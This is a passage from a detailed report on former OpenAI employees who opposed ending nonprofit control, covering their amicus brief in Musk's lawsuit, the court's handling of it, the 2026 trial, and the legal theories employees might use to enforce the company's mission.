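| Jacob Hilton | 2018–2023 | Research | All three | Alignment Research Center (executive director) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2022–2024 | Governance and forecasting | All three | AI Futures Project (executive director) |
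| William Saunders | 2021–2024 | Superalignment | "Right to Warn", brief | Anthropic |
| Carroll Wainwright | 2021–2024 | Alignment | "Right to Warn", brief | An employer he has not named |
| Steven Adler | 2020–2024 | Safety research | Brief, April letter | Not at Anthropic in April 2025 |
| Gretchen Krueger | 2019–2024 | Policy research | Brief, April letter | Not at Anthropic in April 2025 |
| Girish Sastry | 2019–2024 | Policy research | Brief, April letter | Not at Anthropic in April 2025 |

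Six of the seven left OpenAI in 2024, as did most of the other signatories. Some of the anonymous signatories of "Right to Warn" may have signed again later under their own names, which would make the core larger. Few signatories are from OpenAI's early years. Hedley was there in 2017 and 2018, before it had a for-profit business, and Stiennon left in 2020.

In its response to the brief, OpenAI used the signatories' later jobs against them, pointing out that some now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. Markov was one of them, and AIWI lists Saunders and Ziegler there too. An Anthropic employee could benefit from a ruling that held OpenAI back, but Markov told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

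OpenAI repeated the point about Anthropic when the April letter came out, but this time it was wrong. The letter's organisers replied that none of its former OpenAI signatories worked at Anthropic (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). It is unclear whether they had deliberately excluded Anthropic staff.

### Who did the organising

Former employees worked through two overlapping networks rather than a single association with members and officers. Lessig's clients produced the brief, and a coalition of former staff, campaigners, lawyers and academics produced the April letter. Lessig also signed the letter, and five former employees took part in both the brief and the letter.

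Encode, a youth-led campaign group with more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, contributed a lot to the coalition behind the letter. It had opposed the restructuring in court well before the former employees did. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), dated 27 December, responded to the plan that OpenAI had just published. In the proposed brief, Encode argued that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset, which the nonprofit should not sell at any price. The signatories of the April letter made the same argument less than four months later.

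Tyler Whitmer, then at a Los Angeles law firm, was one of Encode's lawyers on that filing. He signed the April letter on behalf of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Two Encode staff members, Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin, also signed it, and all three names come directly after Hedley's at the top of the list. Encode told the court that nobody except itself and its lawyers had paid for its brief. The funding of OpenAI's critics became an issue later in 2025, when the company subpoenaed groups allied with them.

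Encode and some of the former staff had been on the same side since at least the summer of 2024. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and OpenAI opposed it. In August, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's author that OpenAI's objections "do not seem in good faith". The following month, Saunders testified to the US Senate in favour of stronger oversight and whistleblower protection.

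Specialists in free speech and whistleblowing also provided legal help. Jennifer Gibson of Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, signed the April letter. The free-speech scholar Eugene Volokh appears to have joined Lessig as counsel on the brief, according to a comment on the forum thread *11 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief*.

That thread is typical of what the forums contributed. Kokotajlo first revealed his refusal on LessWrong, and its users estimated how many people had signed exit agreements, but neither LessWrong nor the related Effective Altruism Forum directed anyone. Forum users also followed the court filings closely. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* quoted the footnote in which the judge refused the former employees' brief.

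### How small the group was

The eighteen people who put their names to at least one of the three documents are a small fraction of those who have left OpenAI. There is no public total of former employees, but by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed exit agreements. If that estimate is right, the eighteen are fewer than 4% of leavers, and the percentage has presumably fallen as more people have left. About 40 times as many people had signed the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return.

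The group was also unrepresentative of OpenAI's staff. Goldman noted that most of the people on the brief had worked in AI safety, alignment or policy. Most OpenAI employees did other work, and the group had no comparable following among product engineers or sales staff. This made it easier for the company's defenders to see the dispute as a quarrel with one faction, but the signatories had experience with the problems that nonprofit control was supposed to help with.

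Some of OpenAI's best-known critics did not sign either. Goldman's 2024 article named ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Of the ten, only Markov and Wu signed any of the three documents. Leike had criticised OpenAI more sharply in public than several people who did sign, so not signing is poor evidence that someone approved of the company. Former staff had good reasons not to sign, including confidentiality agreements, OpenAI equity and new jobs. But OpenAI had lifted its general ban on criticism almost a year before the April letter, so fear of breaking the exit agreement cannot explain most of the silence by then.

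## What did former employees tell the court in Musk's lawsuit, and did it count?

Twelve former employees described in an April 2025 brief to a federal court what OpenAI's leaders had told staff about nonprofit control. Three weeks later, the judge refused to accept the brief. One of the twelve testified at the trial in 2026, but the case was decided on the time limit for filing claims, without a ruling on whether their account was true.

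### Musk's case

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that suit in June and brought a bigger one in federal court in August. He said that Altman and Brockman had obtained about $44 million from him by promising to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and had then used it to build a business that would make them rich. His claims included fraud, breach of contract and breach of charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break its promises. According to Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025), he added competition claims, one of them about agreements that kept investors from funding OpenAI's rivals. His own company xAI, one of those rivals, joined him as a plaintiff.

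In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop OpenAI's conversion until a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win. But she called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made binding promises, and Fortune (2025) reported that she offered a trial as early as that autumn "given the public interest at stake".

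OpenAI and Microsoft had also asked her to dismiss Musk's claims without a trial. She was still considering those requests when Lessig filed the former employees' brief on 11 April.

By then, anyone who supported Musk's case was helping a competitor of OpenAI. In February he had led a $97.4 billion bid for the company, which OpenAI swiftly rejected. In the same week as the brief, OpenAI countersued him, saying he had "tried every tool available to harm" it, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. But Markov, one of the twelve, wrote that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that the nonprofit needed to keep control in the public interest, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

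The press mostly ignored the difference between backing Musk's lawsuit and backing one argument in it. Reuters' headline, *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), was typical. It was not wrong, since the brief formally supported Musk's side on the motions before the judge. But the twelve former employees needed him to win only the argument that the nonprofit must stay in charge. Their brief did not depend on his competition claims or on whether xAI deserved compensation. Encode had been more careful in December, when it told the court that it supported only "the part of" Musk's motion that sought to stop the restructuring.

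### What the twelve said

The signatories, who included Campbell, Kokotajlo, Hilton and Markov, had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Several had led research or policy work. They argued mainly that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up control. Most of the brief was evidence for this from their own time at the company.

The former employees said that OpenAI had used its nonprofit control to recruit them. According to Reuters, they told the court that executives had repeatedly stressed how important the structure was to the mission, and that many employees had joined because the mission inspired them. The Decoder reports that some had turned down offers from competitors such as Google and Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's conduct ethical. Because these people gave up other jobs based on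 what OpenAI told them, their account is more persuasive than a general statement that the mission was inspiring.

The brief's most specific example was an all-hands meeting in late 2020. According to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), Altman told staff that the nonprofit's governance and oversight were essential to ensuring that "safety and broad societal benefits were prioritized over short-term financial gains".

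The date makes this more useful than anything OpenAI said when it was founded. In 2015 the nonprofit had no business to control, so a promise to operate as a nonprofit could mean several things. By late 2020 the capped-profit company was more than a year old and had taken $1 billion from Microsoft. If the brief is right, Altman was reassuring employees about the same arrangement he proposed to end four years later.

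The signatories also relied on the Charter, and said its promise to develop AI for everyone's benefit was central to their decision to join. They quoted Altman's written testimony to the Senate in 2023 as well. This was good corroboration for their account of what he had told a staff meeting, which outsiders could not check, because the testimony was public and gave nonprofit control the same importance.

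OpenAI's leaders very likely said these things, but it is harder to know how many employees cared. Most of the twelve came from safety, alignment and policy, where people were probably more likely than average to choose an employer for its governance. In November 2023 nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless the nonprofit's directors resigned, so it is hard to argue that nonprofit control was the reason most people stayed at OpenAI.

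### The promise to stop and assist

The brief's main example of what the public would lose was the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI and start helping it. The signatories argued that OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to this once the nonprofit lost control, because shareholders would want the company to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". They also warned that powerful AI would be concentrated in the shareholders' hands.

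Encode had raised the same problem in December, asking how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally start assisting a competitor. That may overstate the legal obstacle, because Delaware law gives a PBC's directors enough discretion that a determined board could probably keep the promise lawfully.

The former employees' version of the argument is stronger because it depends on incentives. If OpenAI were losing the race to AGI, someone would have to be willing to hand its staff and computing power to the winner, which would be extremely expensive for its shareholders. Directors chosen by those shareholders could lawfully agree to do this and still never do it.

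The nonprofit might not have done it either. The closest it came to a test was in November 2023, when its directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. They were willing to consider joining a rival, but they were in a crisis after dismissing their chief executive, so the episode is weak evidence of what a board would do under the Charter in calmer times.

### Markov's "smoke screen"

Markov attached a three-page declaration (a signed statement of evidence) that was much harsher than the brief. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to recruit and keep idealistic people while putting "no real check" on the company's growth. The restructuring plan had further convinced him that the company had used the Charter and its mission "as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public", Goldman reported.

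His distrust began with the exit agreements. He believed Altman had lied about his own role in them, and inferred that Altman was probably also lying about how sincerely OpenAI was committed to its Charter.

That inference is weak. Even if Altman lied about the exit agreements, he could have believed in the Charter when he recruited people and changed his mind once the company needed tens of billions of dollars. Markov could say from his own experience what OpenAI had told him and when he stopped believing it, but he had no direct knowledge of what Altman intended.

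His declaration is also in tension with the brief it accompanied. The twelve told the judge that nonprofit control was a crucial safeguard, while Markov told her that the Charter had provided "no real check". If he was right, what the public would lose in a restructuring is probably a future board's ability to enforce the Charter, which depends on the nonprofit controlling the business. This is a case for preserving an option, a more modest claim than that the structure had been keeping OpenAI safe.

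Leike took a similar position in public, writing that the restructuring was "not what I signed up for" and that the nonprofit needed to uphold the mission. The Decoder also reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy work, warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control. Neither man's name is on the brief, so it doesn't list every well-placed former employee who objected.

### OpenAI's answer

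OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It told reporters that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same", and that other AI companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, used the PBC structure.

Neither of OpenAI's points answered the brief. The twelve former employees had said that the nonprofit would stop controlling the business, which OpenAI did not deny in its statement. They had not said that the nonprofit would disappear. The comparison with other companies was fair in that a PBC is a respectable legal form for an AI laboratory, but Anthropic had never been a charity's subsidiary and had not recruited people by telling them that a charity would be in charge.

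Accepting the statement also meant trusting OpenAI to keep its mission without the control that was supposed to enforce it, and several signatories had already lost that trust. Wainwright had earlier warned against trusting the company when it promises to do the right thing later, according to Firstpost.

### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the motions to dismiss on 1 May 2025. In a footnote to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), she denied the former employees permission to file their brief, explaining in one sentence that it made "factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues.

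When a judge rules on a motion to dismiss, she assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid legal claim. If they would, the case continues and both sides collect evidence. Otherwise the claim is dismissed, and better evidence cannot save it. The twelve former employees were offering to confirm part of Musk's story, which the judge already had to treat as true, so their account added nothing at that stage.

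The employees' evidence was also a poor fit for Musk's claims. A fraud claim depends on what the defendant told the plaintiff and whether the plaintiff relied on it. Gonzalez Rogers applied this strictly in the same order. She dismissed Musk's false advertising claim because he had not shown that OpenAI's public statements misled him, and his own exhibits showed that he had helped write the December 2015 announcement. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. What Altman told a staff meeting in late 2020 may have persuaded employees to stay, but it came too late to influence Musk's decision to donate in 2016. The employees were not making a legal claim of their own.

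The refusal did not visibly harm Musk's case. The judge dismissed several of his claims, including those for racketeering and breach of an express contract, but let him continue with fraud, unjust enrichment and implied contract (a contract that a court infers from how people behaved). The former employees were trying to support the claim closest to their concerns, breach of charitable trust, but it had already survived for the time being in her March order, five weeks before they filed.

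The brief had no legal effect because the court refused it. The judge did not consider it, and it did not change which claims went forward. It was still a public document, and by 1 May national news organisations had been quoting it for almost three weeks.

### Why Encode's brief got in

The same judge had accepted a brief from Encode a few months earlier, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both briefs opposed the end of nonprofit control and raised the stop-and-assist promise, so the different results puzzled people following the case.

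| | Encode | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 December 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Motion | Musk's request for an injunction | Requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss his claims |
| Main content | Why the restructuring would harm the public | What OpenAI had told its staff |
| Result | Accepted | Refused |

Encode told the court that Musk's side consented to its brief but that OpenAI and Microsoft did not, and Law360's list of filings includes Microsoft's opposition to it. A suggestion on the forums that the parties had agreed to the brief was wrong.

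Another explanation was that Encode offered a perspective while the employees offered facts. This fits the judge's footnote and the difference between the two briefs. Encode, which neither had nor claimed inside knowledge, argued from Delaware law. Under that law, the people who run a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals", while the directors of a PBC owe the public no such duty.

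But Encode's brief also made many factual assertions, so if factual content alone were reason enough to reject a brief, the court should have rejected this one too. It cited a survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. It also cited an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI itself had published, in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Few boards have such power over their investors, and Encode pointed out that the nonprofit would lose it in the restructuring.

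The most convincing explanation is the timing. A judge considering an injunction has to weigh evidence and, if the order would affect people outside the case, the public interest. Encode built its brief around the public interest. Altman's text messages and surveys about AI risk were relevant because they helped to show what the public stood to lose. By April the judge had ruled on the injunction and no longer had to consider the public interest. Her footnote refers to the issues "needed to resolve the instant motions", which is consistent with this explanation.

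If that is right, the former employees' mistake was to file four months late. In December, at the injunction stage, the judge could have considered their evidence, which included things that Encode could only infer from documents. She might still have refused. Encode quoted an earlier decision that courts have broad discretion over such briefs, and they do not have to use it consistently.

The court's acceptance of its brief probably didn't help Encode much. Musk lost the motion that the brief supported. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did mention the public interest when she offered an early trial, but Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief by then, and she could have seen without either brief that OpenAI's future mattered to the public.

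### What reached the jury

After the refusal, former employees could still give evidence, but only as witnesses, under oath and open to questions from OpenAI's lawyers. Claims in a brief aren't tested by such questioning, which is one reason judges are wary of briefs that contain a lot of facts.

OpenAI tried to end the case before that could happen. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence was unclear but refused to throw out the accusation that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust. Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. By then, Musk had asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from its board, which made it harder to argue that he was suing only to get his money back.

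Campbell, one of the twelve, testified before the jury, and her evidence was awkward for both sides. Her concern about the new directors' lack of safety experience supported the argument that oversight had weakened. But her reason for signing the 2023 staff letter, that Microsoft would be less careful with AI, was close to OpenAI's argument for the restructuring.

The former directors gave more evidence on whether nonprofit control had worked. Toner in her testimony and McCauley in her deposition (sworn questioning before trial) said that Altman had resisted oversight and given misleading accounts of safety reviews. Their evidence lends some support to Markov's complaint that there was "no real check". The brief's signatories had described a structure in which the nonprofit supervised the business, but Toner and McCauley, who had been in charge of that supervision, said they could not rely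 on what Altman told them.

Both had voted to dismiss Altman and then lost their seats, so they had an interest in showing they had been right. Murati described her own criticisms as purely about management, which suggests that part of the conflict had little to do with the charitable purpose.

Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified. She has children with Musk and had been a plaintiff alongside him, so she was no more neutral than the other witnesses. Musk was questioned about his own AI business, which helps explain why Markov had wanted to keep his distance. When asked under cross-examination whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its chatbot, Musk answered "Partly".

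The judge limited how far the witnesses could explain why nonprofit control mattered. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had endorsed "Right to Warn", could discuss on the stand, the judge replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. That was reasonable in a case about promises to a donor, but many of the former employees wanted a charity to control OpenAI because they thought AGI could be catastrophic. The jury could hear much less about that reason than about OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control.

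### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict.

The two sides had disputed the time limit from the start. OpenAI argued in 2025 that the three-year limit for a fraud claim had started running in 2019, when Altman emailed Musk about the first for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers would not dismiss the claim on that basis. She said the email was about the new company, while Musk's accusation was about promises concerning the nonprofit, and that she could not settle the point on the record she had. A year later, after hearing the evidence about what Musk knew and when, the jurors sided with OpenAI. The three-year cutoff for his federal suit was August 2021, more than two years after OpenAI had publicly announced its capped-profit subsidiary.

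The jurors had to decide when Musk's time to sue ran out, and once they had decided that, they did not need to consider what Altman had promised him. Their finding therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI broke its promises. They could have reached the same verdict whether they believed all of the former employees' account or none of it.

Musk's claim, which had come too late, concerned promises from OpenAI's first years. The twelve former employees mainly objected to a plan to end nonprofit control, which OpenAI had published in December 2024, less than four months before they filed their brief. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, four days after the judge refused the brief, so by the time of the trial there was no such proposal for the jury to judge.

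An appeal could not easily settle the matter either. If a higher court decided that Musk had sued in time, the most likely result would be another trial about what OpenAI had promised him, and the former employees would again be supporting witnesses in his case.

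## Do people recruited on a nonprofit mission have a claim when it changes?

The twelve former employees supported Musk's claims in court and brought none of their own. People who had joined OpenAI on the understanding that a charity controlled it had a reasonable moral claim when its leaders planned to end that control. A legal claim would probably have failed, because staff with equity had gained from OpenAI's growth, many departing employees had signed away their right to sue, and the nonprofit kept control in the end.

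### Why nonprofit status can matter to workers

A researcher can get her salary in writing, but she can't easily get an enforceable promise that her employer will put safety first in situations nobody has foreseen. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, argued that nonprofit status can partly stand in for such a promise. The people who control a nonprofit can't take its profits as cash. They can spend them on better offices or longer holidays, but they value these less than cash, so they gain less than an owner would from letting down customers, donors or employees.

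Suppose, using invented figures, a laboratory has promised to put safety first, and its founder could make $100 million by breaking the promise. The damage to his reputation and conscience would be as bad for him as losing $60 million. If he owns the laboratory, he gains $40 million overall, so he breaks the promise. If the laboratory is a nonprofit, he can spend the $100 million only on perks, which are worth perhaps half as much to him as cash. He would gain $50 million and lose $60 million, so he keeps the promise.

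Suppose a researcher would give up $150,000 a year in pay to work somewhere that keeps this promise. She will turn down $400,000 elsewhere to join the nonprofit for $300,000. But if she thinks there is an even chance that the founder will later turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company and collect his $100 million after all, the promise is worth only $75,000 a year to her, and she should take the other job.

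Glaeser and Shleifer's theory has the same condition. They thought nonprofit status was a "pretty credible commitment" because American law restricts what a converted nonprofit can do with its profits, though they acknowledged some abuses.

The theory of labour donation offers another reason why people might work harder for a nonprofit, or for less money. *Thanks for nothing* (Ghatak and Mueller, 2010) sets out the theory before criticising it. In this theory, a worker who cares about a project may slack off if she expects her manager to rescue it, and a manager who profits from its success has a strong reason to do so. A nonprofit manager has less reason, so the worker knows the result depends on her, and the manager can pay her less to make the effort.

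Ghatak and Mueller found that this works only when motivated workers are plentiful, because for-profit firms outbid nonprofits for them when they are scarce. Ghatak and Mueller also took a "somewhat darker view" of the arrangement, in which the nonprofit form may simply move money from workers to managers.

Some evidence suggests that people accept less pay for a cause. *Making a Difference* (Francois, 2013) quoted a San Francisco Bay Area recruitment agency's rule of thumb that nonprofit jobs pay 25% to 50% less than similar private jobs. Temple University (2025) reported that nonprofit chief executives took pay cuts when their organisations' labour costs rose, and that the cuts were larger among those the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause. Neither finding shows that people accept less because of the limit on profits. They might do so for any employer whose work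 they admired.

### Does this describe OpenAI?

The theory fits OpenAI best before March 2019, when it was still only a charity. After that, the capped-profit company offered what OpenAI called "startup-like equity", and employees could share in the profits. According to Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Musk v. Altman*, all the staff and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property moved to the new company. The profit cap was "north of $250 billion".

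A cap that high barely changes anyone's incentives. In the example above, the founder can again take his $100 million in cash. The remaining safeguard was nonprofit control, under which directors with no financial stake could stop him. People who joined after 2019 because of the structure were therefore trusting a board, a weaker assurance than a ban on taking profits.

Both theories also help explain why the structure came under pressure. Glaeser and Shleifer expected very profitable firms to avoid nonprofit status, because perks are a poor substitute for large profits. AI researchers were scarce, and OpenAI's complaint that rivals could offer them better equity is close to what Ghatak and Mueller predicted.

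People with valuable equity can still have given something up for the mission, because what someone gives up depends on their next-best offer. A researcher who takes $1 million from OpenAI instead of $1.3 million from Google gives up $300,000, and may do it for the mission. The brief's signatories said that some recruits had turned down Google and Anthropic, though there are no public figures for what this cost them. Markov joined the brief even though much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, which is decent evidence that a person can be well paid and still care about the company's structure.

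Money may also be the wrong measure of what these people lost. Glaeser and Shleifer pointed out that competition between employers protects workers, who can leave if one treats them badly. OpenAI's researchers could find other jobs, but they couldn't take back the work they had already done. Someone who thought AGI might be catastrophic, and helped to build it only because a charity would be in charge, has a serious complaint if the charity then loses control, and a large shareholding doesn't resolve that complaint.

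This moral claim has limits. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes" and presented only its commitment to the mission as permanent. A recruit who read this had fair warning that the structure might change, though Altman's later assurances made nonprofit control sound essential. The nonprofit also did not owe its staff a veto. Its duty was to humanity, so if ending its control had served humanity better, the employees' disappointment would not have been a good enough reason to keep it. OpenAI did owe them honesty about the plan and a convincing explanation of how it served the mission.

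### Breach of contract

No former employee appears to have sued OpenAI for abandoning the mission they were recruited on. The simplest claim would be breach of contract. Gonzalez Rogers (2025) ruled on Musk's version of this claim in *Musk v. OpenAI*, writing that a plaintiff must show a contract, their own performance or an excuse for not performing, a breach, and resulting harm. Musk's emails with OpenAI's founders were not enough to establish an express contract. He later dropped his implied contract claim in favour of his unjust enrichment claim, so nobody ruled on whether an implied contract existed.

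An employee relying on what Altman told a staff meeting would also have to show an implied contract and reconcile it with the written terms of the job. In the California Supreme Court's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, an employee argued that his employer's words and conduct amounted to a promise not to dismiss him without good cause. He lost because he had signed a letter that let the company dismiss him at any time. That case was about job security, not governance, but a judge would probably still give more weight to OpenAI's written terms than to employees' memories of a meeting.

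The employee would also have to identify a breach. The twelve cared most about nonprofit control, which OpenAI planned to end but didn't. The recapitalization replaced capped stakes with ordinary shares, but an employee who owned some of those shares would struggle to show harm from the cap's removal.

### The agreements that put the Charter first

The best written evidence for a contract claim is the 2019 paperwork in which staff accepted that the Charter took priority over their own financial stake. The paperwork opened with a notice of these terms in a large purple box, which OpenAI reproduced when it announced the capped-profit company.

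These agreements mainly protected OpenAI from the people who signed them. A later version of the notice to investors, quoted in the forum post *Investing in OpenAI Global, LLC is a high-risk investment*, warned that the company "may never make a profit" and could reinvest all its cash "without any obligation to the Members". If OpenAI had kept its promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it, and OpenAI's equity had become worthless, the agreements would have given the company a strong defence against employees suing over their losses. The published wording does not give employees a right to sue if the company puts profit first.

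They could still argue that they had such a right, because contracts normally bind both sides and the notice described the mission as the company's own duty. Former Google employees made a similar argument in 2021 about Google's motto, "Don't be evil", as WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* reported. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, reasoned that if Google could dismiss people for breaking the motto, then the motto "must have meaning" as a contract term.

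Burgess had a good point about vague language, since juries interpret vague contract terms all the time. But her clients had a concrete injury, because they said they had lost their jobs for objecting when Google did evil. An OpenAI employee dismissed for defending the Charter would have a comparable case, but one who only thought the company had stopped following it would not.

Former employees also lost full membership of the company through which they held their equity. By then, staff equity took the form of units in a separate company, Aestas Management Company. Exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to someone who had resigned declared them a "Withdrawn Member" of that company from their last day, though they could keep vested units. The papers also referred to the company's governing agreement as amended "from time to time", so its terms could change after a person joined. Former employees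 were the people most likely to sue, but only current staff and investors, who had less reason to complain, kept full membership.

For these reasons, the agreements probably bound employees without giving them a useful right of their own. They are better evidence for the moral claim, because OpenAI asked people in writing to put the mission ahead of their own money, and those people could reasonably expect its leaders to do the same.

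### Promissory estoppel

A court can sometimes enforce a promise even without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The promise must be clear, the person who received it must have relied on it reasonably and foreseeably, and that reliance must have left them worse off.

An OpenAI employee could most easily show reliance with another job offer they had turned down, ideally alongside messages from the time saying that nonprofit control was the deciding reason. A clear promise would be harder to find. Altman reportedly told staff in 2020 that nonprofit governance was essential to putting safety first. A listener could easily hear that as a promise to keep the structure, but he was explaining why it mattered and did not say how long it would last. OpenAI's published warning that it might update the structure would also make it harder to show that the reliance was reasonable.

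Proving a loss would be difficult too. A court could compare what the employee earned at OpenAI with what the rejected offer would have paid, but an early employee whose shares had risen sharply would probably have made more by joining OpenAI.

Employees who donated labour may also struggle to recover its value through unjust enrichment. In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI cited a rule that people can recover the value of their services this way only if both sides expected payment. Gonzalez Rogers held that the rule did not apply to Musk, because his claim was not about services. A researcher's claim would be about services, so the rule would apply. Researchers who knowingly accepted lower salaries for a good cause would have weaker claims the more sincerely they meant to donate the difference, because they would not have expected OpenAI to pay it later.

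### Fraudulent inducement

An employee could instead argue that OpenAI had recruited them by deception. In *Lazar v. Superior Court*, Werdegar (1996) confirmed that California employees can sue for this. They must prove that the employer made a statement it knew was false, intending them to rely on it, and that they reasonably did so and suffered a loss. A promise counts as a false statement if the person making it never meant to keep it.

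A clause allowing dismissal at any time does not defeat this kind of claim. In *Agosta v. Astor* (2004), as summarised by Proskauer, an employer went back on the agreed pay within a month and dismissed the employee two days later. The appeal court let the employee sue for fraud despite such a clause.

Musk's lawsuit produced evidence that recruits could have used. According to Gonzalez Rogers, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control" to reduce the risk that the charity would be found to benefit private interests. In May 2023, he praised nonprofit control to the Senate. Someone who joined between those dates after hearing similar praise could argue that OpenAI's leaders were promoting nonprofit control while already planning to end it.

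This is the strongest evidence for any of the legal theories, but it is not proof. People put objectives in planning documents and then change their minds, and the employee would still have to show who had told them what. There is also older evidence from November 2017, when Brockman wrote privately that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would be "a lie" if the founders changed course three months later. The judge thought a jury could read his notes as showing an intention to deceive Musk. The notes would be most useful to people recruited around that time, but those people learned of the for-profit company in 2019 and would have trouble explaining why they waited so long to sue.

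OpenAI (2025) responded to Musk's fraud claim by arguing that it had made no false statement he could sue over, that he had not justifiably relied on one, and that he had sued too late. It could use the same defences against fraud claims by employees. Nobody knows how a jury would have judged them, because Musk abandoned his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

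An employee who proved deception would also have to prove a loss. In *Lacagnina v. Comprehend Systems, Inc* (2018, Justia), a jury awarded $226,446 for fraud to a man whose employer had made false promises about his pay. The trial judge cancelled the award, finding that the fraud had not damaged him, and an appeal court partly reversed the judge's decision. Loss would be harder to prove in a case about who controlled the company than in one about pay.

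### The release and the time limits

Many former employees may have given up these claims when they left. The general release in the 2024 exit papers covered breach of contract, misrepresentation and fraud, including claims employees did not yet know about. It also required disputes to go to private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

OpenAI's concessions in May 2024 did not restore the claims that former employees had released. Those employees could argue that the release was invalid because OpenAI had given them only what they already owned in return. OpenAI could reply that their original equity agreements had required a release. Kokotajlo avoided the problem by refusing to sign.

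The release covered only conduct up to the date of signing. For someone who left in 2024, that includes deception during recruitment but not a promise broken in October 2025. But another clause replaced almost all "prior agreements and understandings" between the employee and OpenAI, so an informal promise about nonprofit control would probably have ended when the employee signed.

Time limits would be less of a problem for employees than they were for Musk. California generally allows two years to sue on an unwritten contract, four on a written one, and three for fraud, counted from when the person discovered the fraud or should have. An employee who relied on nonprofit control could argue that there was nothing to discover until reports of the restructuring appeared in September 2024, which could keep a fraud claim open until September 2027. OpenAI would no doubt answer that its own staff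 should have seen the change coming earlier.

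## Who can go to court to enforce a charity's purpose?

A former employee who won a lawsuit over her own recruitment would get money, but her win would not make OpenAI's nonprofit follow its charitable purpose. Enforcing that purpose takes a different kind of case and is mainly the job of attorneys general. California also lets a charity's directors and a few others sue, while Delaware is stricter. Former employees usually have no right to bring such a case in either state.

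### Why the job falls to attorneys general

If the directors of an ordinary company misuse its money, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to help usually can't sue to enforce its purpose. The California Supreme Court explained in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (Traynor, 1964) that this is because they are "ordinarily indefinite". OpenAI is an extreme case because its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

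Courts have worried that too many people would sue if any possible beneficiary could. Counsel Stack's *Kania v. Chatham* explains why a North Carolina court rejected a lawsuit from an unsuccessful nominee for a charity's award. More than 930 nominees had not won, and the court did not want the trustees to spend their time and money fighting lawsuits from all of them.

Traditionally, the attorney general sues on the public's behalf to enforce a charity's purpose, a practice Traynor traced to the early common law. In the Delaware case *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Marvel (1979) wrote that letting other interested people sue was likely to cause "confusing and vexatious litigation".

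But if the attorney general does nothing, there may be nobody else who can act. Attorneys general's offices are small compared with what they supervise. California had more than 110,000 registered charities, with over $850 billion in assets, according to *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), and the state's attorney general told the court that he could not "work alone". Delaware's attorney general once complained in court that it was unfair to make a charity's beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official", but the judges replied that the law gave him the job.

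Attorneys general in both states are also elected, so they have political reasons to go easy on a popular employer or to attack an unpopular one. This is a general weakness of the system, and it doesn't show that politics decided how Bonta or Jennings handled OpenAI.

### California's list

Public.Law's *Government Code section 12598* gives California's attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charities, which leaves room for other people. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5142* lists everyone who may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

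- the charity itself, or one of its members suing in its name
- an officer of the charity
- a director of the charity
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets held for the charitable purpose
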